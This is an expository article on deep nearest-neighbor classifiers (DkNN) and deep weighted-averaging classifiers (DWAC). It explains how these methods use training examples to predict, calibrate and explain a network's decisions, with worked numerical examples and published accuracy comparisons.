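# Deep nearest-neighbor and weighted-averaging classifiers: what similar training examples show about a network's decision

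## How a neural classifier decides, and what its nearest training examples are

A neural classifier learns from labeled examples to sort inputs, such as photographs or sentences, into a fixed set of classes. An ordinary one makes each prediction from its learned parameters alone. Deep nearest-neighbor and weighted-averaging classifiers also use the training examples when they predict. They find the examples that the network represents most like the new input, and use those examples' labels to make the prediction or to judge it. The two main methods are DkNN and DWAC. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) introduced DkNN, which pools the labels of similar training examples from every layer of a trained network. *Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers* (Card, Zhang and Smith, 2019) introduced DWAC, a network that predicts by averaging training labels, with more weight on examples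 it represents as closer to the new input. Both teams wanted users to be able to inspect labeled examples instead of a mass of parameters.

### Layers, representations and the softmax

A deep network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them and passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice, the ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero. The list of numbers a layer outputs for an input is that layer's representation, or embedding, of the input.

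*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017; first published in 2012) describes a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Its input is 150,528 numbers, three color values for each of 224 × 224 pixels. It has eight layers of weights, and its last hidden layer, just before the output, represents each photograph as 4,096 numbers. Networks for text start with a vector for each word, and their layers combine these vectors into higher-level representations (Sun, Yang and colleagues, *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, 2021).

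An ordinary classifier ends with a linear map and a softmax. In the notation of Card and colleagues,

$$P(y=k\mid x)=\frac{\exp(h_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{c}\exp(h_j)},\qquad h=W f(x)+b.$$

Here $f(x)$ is the last hidden representation, $c$ is the number of classes, $W$ is a table of learned weights with one row per class, and $b$ is a list of learned offsets. The linear map gives each class a score $h_k$, which is a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation plus an offset. The softmax exponentiates the scores to make them positive, then divides each result by their total so that they add up to one. The softmax confidence is the probability of the top class. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between scores. With two classes, a gap of 1 gives probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, and a gap of 10 gives the leading class 0.99995.

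No training example appears in this formula. Training used the examples to adjust $W$, $b$ and the weights inside $f$ in many small steps. Deleting the whole training set afterwards would not change the network's predictions.

Tracing a network's prediction back to particular training examples requires an extra method. Influence functions, a family of methods covered in the review by Sun and colleagues, estimate how the learned weights, and therefore the prediction, would change if one example had counted slightly more in training. This takes a lot of computation for large networks. Looking up neighbors usually takes less, but it finds the examples that lie close to the input in the trained network's representation, whether or not they had much effect on the weights.

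### Voting among neighbors

The k-nearest-neighbor rule keeps all the training examples and fits no weights. For a new input it computes the distance to every stored example, picks the $k$ closest, and outputs the most common label among them. Each of those $k$ labels is a neighbor vote. Two ways of measuring closeness matter most here:

$$d(u,v)=\sqrt{\sum_i (u_i-v_i)^2},\qquad \cos(u,v)=\frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

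The left-hand formula is Euclidean distance, or straight-line distance. The right-hand formula is cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, whatever their lengths. Cosine distance is 1 minus cosine similarity. Card and colleagues use Euclidean distance, and Papernot and McDaniel use cosine similarity.

Suppose a network represents each animal photograph with two numbers, and its output layer takes the first as the score for "dog" and the second as the score for "cat". The training set has six photographs, and the network represents a new photograph as (1, 2).

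| Stored photograph | Label | Position | Distance to (1, 2) | Cosine similarity to (1, 2) | Distance to (10, 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | cat | (1, 3) | 1.00 | 0.990 | 19.2 |
| B | cat | (2, 3) | 1.41 | 0.992 | 18.8 |
| C | cat | (2, 4) | 2.24 | 1.000 | 17.9 |
| D | dog | (3, 2) | 2.00 | 0.868 | 19.3 |
| E | dog | (3, 1) | 2.24 | 0.707 | 20.2 |
| F | dog | (4, 2) | 3.00 | 0.800 | 19.0 |

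The score for cat is 2 and the score for dog is 1, so the softmax confidence in "cat" is 0.73. With $k=3$ and Euclidean distance, the neighbors are A, B and D, which give two votes for cat and one for dog. With cosine similarity, the neighbors are A, B and C, and all three votes are for cat. With $k=6$, the vote is tied. The photograph and the network are the same each time, so a neighbor vote is hard to interpret without knowing which distance measure and $k$ were used.

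The rule can also be applied to raw inputs, but it is much less accurate there. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs in ten classes, comparing pixels classifies about 40% of test images correctly, according to the course notes *Cs231n Intro To Image Classification*. A four-layer network by Krizhevsky and colleagues classifies 89% correctly. Pixel distances mostly reflect backgrounds and overall color, so a white cat on a lawn may well be closer to a white dog on a lawn than to a black cat on a sofa. When each input consists of very many numbers, the training examples are also spread so thinly that being "close" means little. Raw text has a similar problem. "A dull film" and "a tedious movie" share only the word "a" despite their similar meaning, while "good" and "not good" differ by only one word.

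Training changes which inputs are close together in a network's representation. To give the right class the top score, the network has to move inputs of different classes to places that a linear map can separate, and differences that do not help with this, such as the color of the lawn in a photograph of a cat, can shrink. Distances in the representation therefore depend on the network and its task, and a second network trained on other classes could give the same photograph quite different neighbors. Softmax training also does not require examples of a class to be close together. Two cats can be far apart as long as both fall on the correct side of the boundary.

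### Calibration and unfamiliar inputs

Softmax confidence looks like the probability of being right. Calibration is the degree to which it behaves like one. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, put it this way: of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct, and the same should hold at every other level. The common summary figure is the expected calibration error. One sorts $n$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps in proportion to bin size:

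$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Suppose 60 of 100 predictions have an average confidence of 0.95 and 51 of them are right, while the other 40 have an average confidence of 0.70 and 28 are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.10 and zero, so the error, averaged over all 100 predictions, is 0.06.

Guo and colleagues found that a 110-layer image network of the time was much more confident than accurate, and the DkNN and DWAC papers both gave poor calibration as a reason to look beyond the softmax. This reason is weaker than it sounds, because calibration can be improved with temperature scaling, which takes little computation. It divides all the scores by a single number fitted to held-out data. This doesn't change the order of the classes, so accuracy stays the same. Guo and colleagues found it surprisingly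 effective on most datasets, and *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) uses it as a baseline.

Good calibration on ordinary test data does not guarantee good calibration on out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike the data the network was trained on. A truck shown to the cat-and-dog classifier is one example. Multiplying the representation of the photograph at (1, 2) by ten moves it to (10, 20). The score gap there is 10 and the softmax confidence is 0.99995, even though the distance to the nearest training example has grown from 1.0 to 17.9.

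*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that for almost every direction in input space, the confidence of a ReLU network tends to 1 as the input moves outward. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions and is linear (up to a constant) inside each one. An input that moves outward along a ray from the origin eventually enters a region it never leaves, and from there the gaps between class scores grow in proportion to distance. The proof assumes only that no two classes have identical linear weights in that region. Temperature scaling doesn't prevent this, because it divides the scores by a fixed number and the gaps still grow without limit.

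Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a maximum. A softmax classifier can also avoid the defect. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding a suitable extra class rules out arbitrarily high confidence far from the data. Hein and colleagues give another way to avoid the defect, the radial basis function network, whose class scores are sums of terms that shrink to zero with distance from the training points. Far from all of these points, every score is near zero, so the softmax spreads its probability almost evenly across the classes.

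Counting neighbor votes does not solve the problem by itself. At (10, 20) the three nearest photographs by Euclidean distance are C, B and F, two cats and a dog, the same tally as at (1, 2). Each photograph also has the same cosine similarity to both positions, because they lie in the same direction from the origin. The warning sign is the distance of 17.9, which a count of labels does not include.

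### Early history

Nearest-neighbor classification is much older than deep learning. Wilson (1972) credits the idea to Fix and Hodges, in 1952. Cover and Hart proved its best-known guarantee in 1967. Let $R^*$ be the Bayes error, the lowest error rate that any classifier could reach given how much the classes overlap. With two classes and an unlimited supply of training examples, the error rate $R$ of the rule that copies the single nearest label satisfies

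$$R^*\le R\le 2R^*(1-R^*).$$

With enough data, the nearest example is so close to the new input that its label is effectively a second draw from the same odds. If 90% of such inputs are cats, the best possible guess is wrong 10% of the time. Copying the neighbor's label is wrong whenever the two draws differ, which happens 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time. Cover and Hart's proof of their error bound required some conditions on the data, and Devroye (1981) proved the bound for all distributions in *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination*. The bound still assumes unlimited data. With a finite training set, the nearest example may be far away, and how far depends on the representation.

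Nadaraya and Watson had independently proposed a smoother rule in 1964. Their estimator averages the labels of all training examples, with weights from a function $K$ that falls with distance:

$$\hat m(x)=\frac{\sum_i y_i\,K(x,x_i)}{\sum_j K(x,x_j)}.$$

For classification, $y_i$ is 1 if example $i$ belongs to the class and 0 otherwise. With $K=\exp(-d^2)$, the photograph at (1, 2) gets a probability of 0.95 for cat. At (10, 20) the probability is nearly 1, because all the weights are tiny but C's is much larger than the others, so C gets nearly all the weight after dividing by the total. This average can therefore be as overconfident as a softmax far from the data, but the tiny total weight before the division shows that the photograph is far from the training examples.

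The use of neighbors to explain a neural network dates from 1999. As Keane and Kenny recount in *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks* (2019), Caruana and colleagues proposed explaining a network's predictions of death from pneumonia by presenting the training patients whose hidden-layer representations were closest to the new patient's, measured by Euclidean distance. They published no detailed results or user trials. Around the same time, Shin and Park paired a network with a neighbor search over the input features, weighting each feature by how much it mattered to the network. One of their weighting methods was to set a feature to zero and measure how much the prediction changed.

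Papernot and McDaniel name Caruana and colleagues as the pioneers of explaining a network's predictions with retrieved cases. Evidence that this helps people was slow to follow. Keane and Kenny went through 1,102 search results and found 21 distinct systems that use the approach, but fewer than five papers with adequate user tests.

### Three roles for neighbors

Neighbors can be used to make a prediction, to check one the network made another way, or only to illustrate it. To see how these uses differ, suppose someone changes the stored label of photograph B in the cat-and-dog example from cat to dog without retraining the network.

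If the prediction is computed from the neighbors' labels, the output changes. The three-neighbor vote at (1, 2) was two to one for cat and is now two to one for dog. The k-nearest-neighbor rule, the Nadaraya-Watson estimator and DWAC all compute predictions this way. For these methods, a list of the examples with their labels and weights fully describes the last step of the computation. It leaves out the earlier steps, and Card and colleagues concede that it remains hard to explain why their network weights the examples as it does.

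When neighbors are used as a check, the softmax output is still "cat" with confidence 0.73, but the neighbors are evidence against that label, so a user has reason to look again. Papernot and McDaniel designed DkNN to test whether each layer's computation is consistent with the network's final prediction. DkNN also outputs its own label, which can differ from the softmax's, so it belongs partly with the methods that predict from neighbors.

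When the neighbors only illustrate a prediction, relabeling B changes neither the prediction nor its scores. The user sees a "dog" displayed beside a prediction of "cat". The pneumonia system worked this way, and so do the "twin systems" of Keane and Kenny, in which the network supplies the prediction and a separate neighbor search supplies the explanation. Keane and Kenny left open whether DkNN is a twin system. Sun and colleagues class neighbor lookup as a post-hoc method, meaning one used only after the main network has finished training. Card and colleagues observe that the neighbors only approximate what a softmax network is doing. The softmax in the example computed 0.73 from a score gap of 1. Any other training set that led to the same weights would have given the same number, with different photographs beside it.

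## Voting with the nearest training examples in every layer

DkNN uses an ordinary trained network without changing its weights. It replaces only the last step, the softmax's choice of class, with a vote among the nearest training examples at every layer.

### The algorithm

Preparation takes one pass over the training data. One runs every training example through the network and stores each layer's representation of it, along with the example's label. For a new input $x$, DkNN then does the following:

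1. It runs $x$ through the network and records the representation at each of the $l$ layers.
2. At each layer $\lambda$, it finds the $k$ training examples whose stored representations at that layer are closest to that of $x$.
3. It collects the labels of these $k$ examples in a list $\Omega_\lambda$, repeats included.
4. For each candidate label $j$, it counts the entries in all the lists that differ from $j$.

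The count is the nonconformity score, a measure of how badly the label $j$ fits the input, given the training data:

$$\alpha(x,j)=\sum_{\lambda=1}^{l}\bigl|\{i\in\Omega_\lambda : i\neq j\}\bigr|.$$

The number of neighbors with a label other than $j$, summed over all layers, ranges from 0 to $lk$. A training example that is among the input's nearest neighbors at several layers votes once at each of them.

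Suppose a network has three layers, $k$ is 5, and the input is a photograph of an animal.

| Layer | Neighbor votes | Against "cat" | Against "dog" | Against "fox" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 cat, 2 dog, 1 fox | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 cat, 1 dog | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 cat | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 11 cat, 3 dog, 1 fox | 4 | 12 | 14 |

The nonconformity scores are 4 for cat, 12 for dog and 14 for fox. Each is 15 minus the label's votes. In general, $\alpha(x,j)=lk-V_j$, where $V_j$ is the number of votes for $j$ over all layers, so the label with the lowest score has the most votes.

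DkNN first turns each label's score into a p-value, then predicts the label with the largest p-value. The p-value is the share of held-out calibration examples whose own correct labels scored at least as high. A lower score never gets a smaller p-value than a higher one, so DkNN still predicts the label with the most votes unless p-values tie. Ties can occur even when the vote is lopsided. For example, if no calibration example scored above 3, cat, dog and fox all get a p-value of zero. Papernot and McDaniel report that identical p-values are uncommon in practice.

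The *DkNN* documentation page in the software library scio likewise describes the basic version of the method as equivalent to counting the neighbors' classes. The library also has an option to compare each candidate label only with calibration examples of the same class, which breaks this equivalence. If cats are hard to recognize, the calibration cats will have high scores, so a high score for "cat" will look ordinary and "cat" can beat a label with more votes.

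### Counting every layer equally

Papernot and McDaniel search every layer because the input itself belongs to the correct class. If the network predicts the wrong class, some layer must have moved the representation toward examples of that class, and the neighbors' labels should show which one.

This argument is weaker for early layers. An input can belong to a class without lying near other members of it. Distances between raw pixels don't predict class well, and the first layer is only one step away from the pixels, so disagreement there is normal for many ordinary photographs. In the example above, three of the four votes against "cat" come from the first layer.

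Calibration partly corrects for this, because the calibration examples also have mixed votes in their early layers. But it doesn't change which label has the most votes. Suppose the first layer gives five votes for dog, the next gives four for dog and one for cat, and the last gives five for cat. Dog wins nine to six, although the last layer is unanimous for cat. Papernot and McDaniel found early votes useful for images altered to fool a network, because the votes in the first layers sometimes still favored the right class. For an unaltered photograph, the last layer is probably more reliable.

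Later experiments support giving more weight to late layers. *KNN-enhanced Deep Learning Against Noisy Labels* (2020) plotted the representations of CIFAR-10 images in a 32-layer network. Shallow layers mixed the classes, while the last convolutional layer and the fully connected layer after it separated them into clusters. *DINOv3* (2025) trained a linear classifier on each layer of a vision network with 7 billion parameters, and classification improved smoothly with depth.

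Earlier layers can hold information that the last layer has lost. *Vertical Fusion* (2026) trained a separate probe, a simple classifier that reads one layer, on each of the 12 layers of the vision network DINOv2 ViT-B. Depending on the dataset, at least one earlier probe was right on 18% to 76% of the images that the last layer's probe got wrong. These figures are an upper limit on what combining layers could gain, because they assume that it is known which of the 11 earlier probes to trust on each image. A vote has to pick a label without knowing this, and it also counts the layers that are wrong.

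One remedy is to drop the weak layers. *REGroup* (2020), which combines class rankings from several layers, tested each layer on 10,000 ImageNet photographs that the full network classified correctly. It kept the later layers that reached at least 75% accuracy, which left five layers in each of two standard networks. Another is to multiply each layer's prediction by a weight before adding them up, as *DeepConsensus* (2018) does. Neither method uses neighbors, but either change would be easy to make in DkNN's formula.

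Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers*, kept the neighbor votes but changed what counts as a bad sign. Their method, JTLA, first learns what votes are usual at each layer for inputs that the network assigns to a given class. It then measures how far the new votes depart from that pattern:

$$T=\sum_i k_i\log\frac{k_i}{k\,\pi_i}.$$

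Here $k_i$ is the number of votes for class $i$ at the layer, and $\pi_i$ is the share of votes that class $i$ usually gets there. Suppose that inputs classified as cats usually get first-layer votes that are 40% cat, 40% dog and 20% fox. The example's two votes for cat, two for dog and one for fox match these shares, so $T$ is zero, whereas DkNN counts three disagreements. If the usual last-layer votes are 98% cat, 1% dog and 1% fox, then four votes for cat and one for dog give $T=2.18$, whereas DkNN counts one disagreement.

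JTLA converts each layer's $T$ into a p-value before combining the layers, so a layer with naturally noisy votes cannot dominate the total. Raghuram and colleagues found that JTLA was better than DkNN in all their comparisons at detecting out-of-distribution images, such as house numbers shown to a network trained on CIFAR-10. JTLA differs from DkNN in several ways, so this result does not show how much of the gain came from treating the layers separately.

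In *A Framework for Uncertainty Quantification Based on Nearest Neighbors Across Layers*, Font, Jorro-Aragoneses and Alaíz (2025) recorded for each layer whether the majority label had changed since the layer before and how mixed the votes were, instead of pooling the votes. They then fitted a logistic regression, a simple weighted-sum classifier, to predict from these values whether the network was wrong, so the layers' weights were learned from data. With a small network on CIFAR-10, the regression ranked a randomly chosen correct prediction above a randomly chosen error 73.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for softmax confidence. The gain is small, and unlike DkNN, the method needs labeled errors to learn from.

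### Neighbors, distances and stored labels

Papernot and McDaniel tried a range of values for $k$ in a grid search and chose 75. With four layers, this gives 300 votes per input. Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors*, used the same $k$ for text and found that their results did not depend much on it. Font and colleagues tried values from 3 to 20 and found that larger ones usually predicted errors better, but their measure of changing majority labels worked best with three neighbors on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Raghuram and colleagues set $k$ to $n^{0.4}$, rounded up to a whole number, where $n$ is the number of examples. With 50,000 examples, this gives 76.

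Class size also matters. If a class has only 30 training examples, it can get at most 30 of the 75 votes at any layer, so even a typical member of the class gets at least 45 disagreeing votes per layer. Ordinary calibration compares this member with examples of much larger classes, so the rare class looks poorly supported only because it is small.

Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, note that DkNN's cosine similarity is equivalent to Euclidean distance if one first scales every vector to length one. For such vectors

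$$\lVert u-v\rVert^2=2-2\cos(u,v),$$

so both measures put the neighbors in the same order. Without the scaling they can disagree, as they did for the photograph at (1, 2). Software does not always follow the original choice. The default in scio is Euclidean distance, and Font and colleagues use Bray–Curtis distance, which divides the sum of the absolute differences between two vectors by the sum of the absolute values of their coordinatewise totals. Two programs that both offer neighbor votes across layers may therefore retrieve different examples from the same network.

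Descriptions of the method also differ on which labels to store. Papernot and McDaniel store the labels in the training set, while Wallace and colleagues describe the stored labels as the network's predictions for the training examples. Suppose the network classifies all five neighbors of an input as cats, but one is labeled "dog" in the training set. The vote is four to one for cat with training labels and unanimous with predictions. Using training labels compares the network with the data, including any errors in the data, whereas using predictions only tests whether the network treats the new input as it treated similar ones, which hides its mistakes on the training set. The two versions are nearly the same for a network that classifies almost all of its training examples correctly.

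### Memory and search

A softmax classifier can discard its training data after training, but DkNN has to store each training image's representation in every layer, which takes much more space than the image itself. Papernot and McDaniel's network for MNIST has three convolutional layers, which slide small filters over the image, and a final linear layer. The layer sizes they list imply that the network represents each image with 12,544 numbers in the first layer, then 3,200, 128 and 10, for a total of 15,882. At four bytes per number, storing these for 60,000 training images takes about 3.8 gigabytes. The first layer accounts for 79% of that storage and a quarter of the votes. The network's weights, some 710,000 numbers, need less than 3 megabytes.

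An exact search also increases the computation needed for a prediction by a factor of more than a hundred. Running a new image through the network takes about 8.6 million multiplications, while comparing it with every stored representation takes about 950 million.

Papernot and McDaniel avoided most of these comparisons with locality-sensitive hashing. A hash function assigns each vector to a bucket, and a locality-sensitive one tends to put similar vectors in the same bucket. Sitawarin and Wagner used cross-polytope hashing, a variant that applies the same random rotation to all the vectors and then assigns each one to the nearest coordinate axis. The program keeps several tables of buckets, each with its own rotation. It looks up the new input's bucket in every table and computes exact similarities only for the examples it finds there. If a true neighbor has a 50% chance of sharing the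 input's bucket in one table, it has a 99.9% chance of doing so in at least one of ten independent tables.

The search can still miss some true neighbors and return more distant examples instead. This matters less for the prediction, which adds up several hundred votes, than for someone who wants to look at the closest examples. Wallace and colleagues wanted small changes in the vote to be accurate, so they replaced hashing with an exact search using a k-d tree. The tree splits the stored vectors by one coordinate at a time, which lets the search skip groups that are too far away. With hundreds of coordinates, the search can skip very little and is almost as slow as comparing the input with every stored vector.

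Hashing saves time but not memory, because the tables are stored in addition to the vectors. Raghuram and colleagues save both time and memory by compressing each layer's representation to fewer numbers before an approximate search. Whether a project needs approximation depends mostly on the size of its data. *ResMem* (2023), which corrects a network's output using stored examples, used exact search for its image datasets but found it infeasible for its language data. *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* (2019) describes a system by Dubey and colleagues that uses approximate search on more than a billion images. That system averages the neighbors' softmax outputs instead of counting their labels.

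For modern networks, storing the outputs of every layer is a bigger obstacle than searching them. ViT-B/16, a common mid-sized vision network, has 12 main layers, each of which represents a photograph as 197 vectors of 768 numbers. Storing all of these vectors for the 1.28 million ImageNet training images would take about 9.3 terabytes. Storing only the summary vector that the network uses for classification would take 47 gigabytes for all 12 layers, or about 4 gigabytes for the last layer alone.

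### Accuracy

Papernot and McDaniel compared DkNN with the softmax output of the same networks on three image datasets.

| Dataset | Task | Softmax | DkNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 99.2% | 99.1% |
| SVHN | House numbers in street photographs | 90.6% | 90.9% |
| GTSRB | Traffic signs of 43 types | 93.4% | 93.6% |

These differences are too small to show that either method is more accurate. On MNIST, 750 test images went into the calibration set, leaving 9,250, so a difference of 0.1 percentage points is about nine images. Replacing the softmax with a vote barely changed the accuracy of these three networks, which were small, with at most five layers of weights.

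Sitawarin and Wagner independently rebuilt the MNIST experiment and found a somewhat larger drop in accuracy. Their network classified 99.24% of the test images correctly and DkNN 98.83%, or about 108 errors instead of 70. Nearest-neighbor voting on the raw pixels reached 95.74%, so most of DkNN's advantage over it comes from the representations the network learned. On text, Wallace and colleagues found that DkNN's accuracy was within 0.4 percentage points of the softmax's on all six of their tasks.

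### Neighbor votes in larger networks

Researchers now routinely use neighbor voting to test how good a large vision network's representations are, but the method is simpler than DkNN because they normally search only the final representation. *Two Global Crops Suffice* (2026) classifies each ImageNet test photograph by its 10 nearest neighbors in the full training set, using cosine similarity. *A Mixed Diet Makes DINO An Omnivorous Vision Encoder* (2026) weights each neighbor's vote in proportion to $\exp(s/0.07)$, where $s$ is the cosine similarity, so a neighbor with a similarity of 0.9 counts about four times as much as one with 0.8. The paper tries five values of $k$ from 5 to 100 and reports the best result. Neither procedure checks whether earlier layers agree with the final class.

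Published runs of the full, every-layer method on networks of this size are hard to find. In the closest test, reported in *DANCE*, Feng, Reich and colleagues (2026) applied a one-layer version of DkNN with 75 neighbors to two CLIP networks, which learn from images paired with text. They used 11 image datasets and adapted the networks' representations to each one before searching for neighbors. On ViT-B/16, the higher-scoring network, they list the same 85.6% accuracy for DkNN and every other method with the same adaptation. This figure is therefore almost certainly the accuracy of the adapted classifier, so the test gives little evidence of how well the votes alone would classify.

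The test measured how well the nonconformity score builds prediction sets, which are lists of labels meant to include the right one with a chosen probability. With a target of 90%, the DkNN sets contained the right label 93.6% of the time and had 4.26 labels on average. Sets built from the adapted classifier's own class scores contained it 90.4% of the time with an average of only 2.21 labels. With a target of 95%, however, DkNN's coverage varied less from class to class than that of any other method, on both networks.

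The large sets may be partly due to the choice of $k = 75$. Feng and colleagues drew the neighbors from 40% of each dataset's test images. ImageNet's usual evaluation set has 50 photographs in each of 1,000 classes, so that leaves about 20 per class. At least about 55 of the 75 votes must go to wrong labels, however good the representation is.

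## Predicting with a weighted average of training labels

DkNN finds neighboring training examples using a network already trained for softmax output. DWAC builds the comparison with training examples into the network from the start, so the network is trained to learn a representation in which a distance-weighted average of labels gives the right class.

### From distances to probabilities

Card and colleagues keep the network $f$ and the linear map after it, $h=Wf(x)+b$, and remove the softmax. The numbers in $h$ are no longer class scores. They are coordinates, and the designer can choose how many there are. DWAC compares the new input's $h$ with the stored $h_i$ of each of the $t$ training examples, and the probability of a class is its share of the total weight:

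$$P(y=k\mid x)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{t}\mathbb{I}(y_i=k)\,w(h,h_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{t}w(h,h_j)},\qquad w(h,h_i)=\exp\!\left(\frac{-\lVert h-h_i\rVert^2}{2\sigma}\right).$$

The indicator $\mathbb{I}(y_i=k)$ is 1 if example $i$ has label $k$ and 0 otherwise. The weight function is a Gaussian kernel with $\sigma$ fixed at ½, so an example at distance $d$ has weight $\exp(-d^2)$.

Suppose there are three training examples. Two belong to class A, at squared distances of 0.25 and 1, and one belongs to class B, at a squared distance of 1. Their weights are 0.779, 0.368 and 0.368, so

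$$P(A)=\frac{0.779+0.368}{0.779+0.368+0.368}=0.757.$$

Users of the classical Nadaraya-Watson estimator have to choose a bandwidth, $\sigma$, which controls how quickly the weights fall with distance. Card and colleagues can keep $\sigma$ constant because the network can stretch or shrink its representation, which has the same effect as changing $\sigma$. If the network doubled every distance in the example, the squared distances would be 1, 4 and 4, and $P(A)$ would rise to 0.955.

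As with the classical estimator, the probability can be high even when every training example is far away. Card and colleagues therefore base DWAC's credibility measure on the weights before the division. One test image from Fashion MNIST, a dataset of clothing photographs, shows wide-legged trousers, which are rare in the training data. DWAC classified it correctly and the closest training images look similar, but their weights are low, so the user can see that the prediction has little support.

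### Training without the example's own label

DWAC's loss is the usual log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. Computing that probability from the whole training set at every step would take too long, so Card and colleagues estimate it from the other examples in the same minibatch $\mathcal{B}$, a small random group:

$$\hat P_j(k)=\frac{\sum_{i\neq j,\;y_i=k}w(h_i,h_j)}{\sum_{i\neq j}w(h_i,h_j)},\qquad i\in\mathcal{B}.$$

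Here $\hat P_j(k)$ is the estimated probability that example $j$ belongs to class $k$.

Like older neighbor-based losses, this one falls when examples with the same label move closer together and others move apart.

The sums must leave out example $j$ itself. Its distance to itself is zero, so it would always have a weight of 1. The network could then bring the loss close to zero by spreading all the examples far apart, so that each one predicted its own label, but this would not improve predictions for new inputs.

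The minibatch must also contain another example of the same class, because otherwise the estimated probability is zero and the loss is infinite. With 20 equally common classes and minibatches of 32, about one example in five would be the only one of its class. Using large minibatches or drawing the comparison examples class by class reduces this problem.

Each epoch, or pass through the training data, took about 50% longer than with a softmax. Most of the extra time went into checking accuracy on held-out data after each epoch, because the updated network had to process every training example again. After training, only the final $h_i$ need to be stored. Fashion MNIST has 60,000 training images, and storing ten numbers for each image takes 2.4 megabytes in total. DkNN needs 3.8 gigabytes for MNIST, which has the same number of training images.

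The designer can also limit the representation to two coordinates and plot it directly. On Fashion MNIST, this reduced accuracy somewhat, but all the footwear appears in one area of the plot. On Amazon product reviews, the two-coordinate network arranged the reviews gradually from one star to five, although the loss treats the ratings as unordered classes.

### Accuracy and calibration on nine datasets

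Card and colleagues trained DWAC and softmax networks of equal size on nine datasets. The table gives averages over five runs. Lower calibration error is better. The last three columns give the share of test inputs for which the $k$ closest training examples alone give the same label as the full average.

| Dataset | Accuracy, softmax | Accuracy, DWAC | Calibration error, softmax | Calibration error, DWAC | Same label, k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
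|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income (table) | 0.851 | 0.850 | 0.012 | 0.018 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Covertype (table) | 0.774 | 0.760 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Lending Club (table) | 0.956 | 0.955 | 0.007 | 0.014 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Fashion MNIST (images) | 0.928 | 0.927 | 0.006 | 0.003 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 0.898 | 0.897 | 0.011 | 0.009 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
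| Subjectivity (text) | 0.948 | 0.946 | 0.020 | 0.023 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Stack Overflow (text) | 0.869 | 0.866 | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| IMDB (text) | 0.905 | 0.904 | 0.029 | 0.024 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Amazon (text) | 0.740 | 0.738 | 0.008 | 0.004 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

DWAC was slightly less accurate on all nine datasets, which is unlikely to be chance. On eight of them, the gap was at most 0.3 percentage points, no larger than the spread between runs. On Covertype, where the task is to predict forest type from map data, DWAC was 1.4 points less accurate.

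DWAC was better calibrated on both image datasets and two of the text datasets, but worse on all three tabular datasets. Both methods were well calibrated on ordinary test data, so there was little room for improvement.

### Short explanations

A complete explanation of a DWAC prediction lists every training example with its weight, which can mean hundreds of thousands of entries. The list can stop early once the remaining weight is too small to change which class wins. In the example with three training examples, the closest one determines the label by itself because its weight of 0.779 exceeds the other two combined. But Card and colleagues found that for most test inputs, the list must include a substantial proportion of the training examples before it can stop.

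This is because many small weights add up. Suppose the training set also had 1,000 examples of class B at a squared distance of 5. Each would weigh only 0.0067, but together they would add 6.7 to class B. $P(A)$ would fall from 0.757 to 0.14, so the classifier would predict B, while someone who saw only the three closest examples would expect A.

A short list of the closest examples usually gives the same label as the full prediction. On CIFAR-10, the single closest example matches the full prediction 96% of the time. But on Covertype, even the 100 closest examples give a different label for 17% of inputs. A hundred is also more than most people will read; *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* (2026) tests sets of 1, 5, 10 and 25 as sizes that people can interpret.

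The failures are probably most common when the top classes have nearly equal probability, and these are the predictions a user most wants explained. Software can detect the failures because it has already computed the full average, and it can also show how much of the total weight the listed examples hold. But the short list doesn't reproduce the probability. With $k=1$, for example, the truncated average always gives a probability of 1.

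### The Nadaraya-Watson head

Wang and Sabuncu (2022), in *A Flexible Nadaraya-Watson Head Can Offer Explainable and Calibrated Classification*, studied a close relative of DWAC for images. Their weights use plain distance instead of squared distance, and a temperature $\tau$:

$$w(x,x_i)=\frac{\exp(-\lVert g(x)-g(x_i)\rVert/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(-\lVert g(x)-g(x_j)\rVert/\tau)}.$$

Here $g$ is the network, and the weights already add up to one. With $\tau=1$, the three earlier training examples give $P(A)=0.726$. Lowering the temperature to $\tau=0.5$ puts more weight on the closest examples and raises $P(A)$ to 0.788. Unsquared distance leaves more weight on remote examples than DWAC's squared distance does. At a distance of 3 with $\tau=1$, the weight before normalization is 0.050, about 400 times DWAC's.

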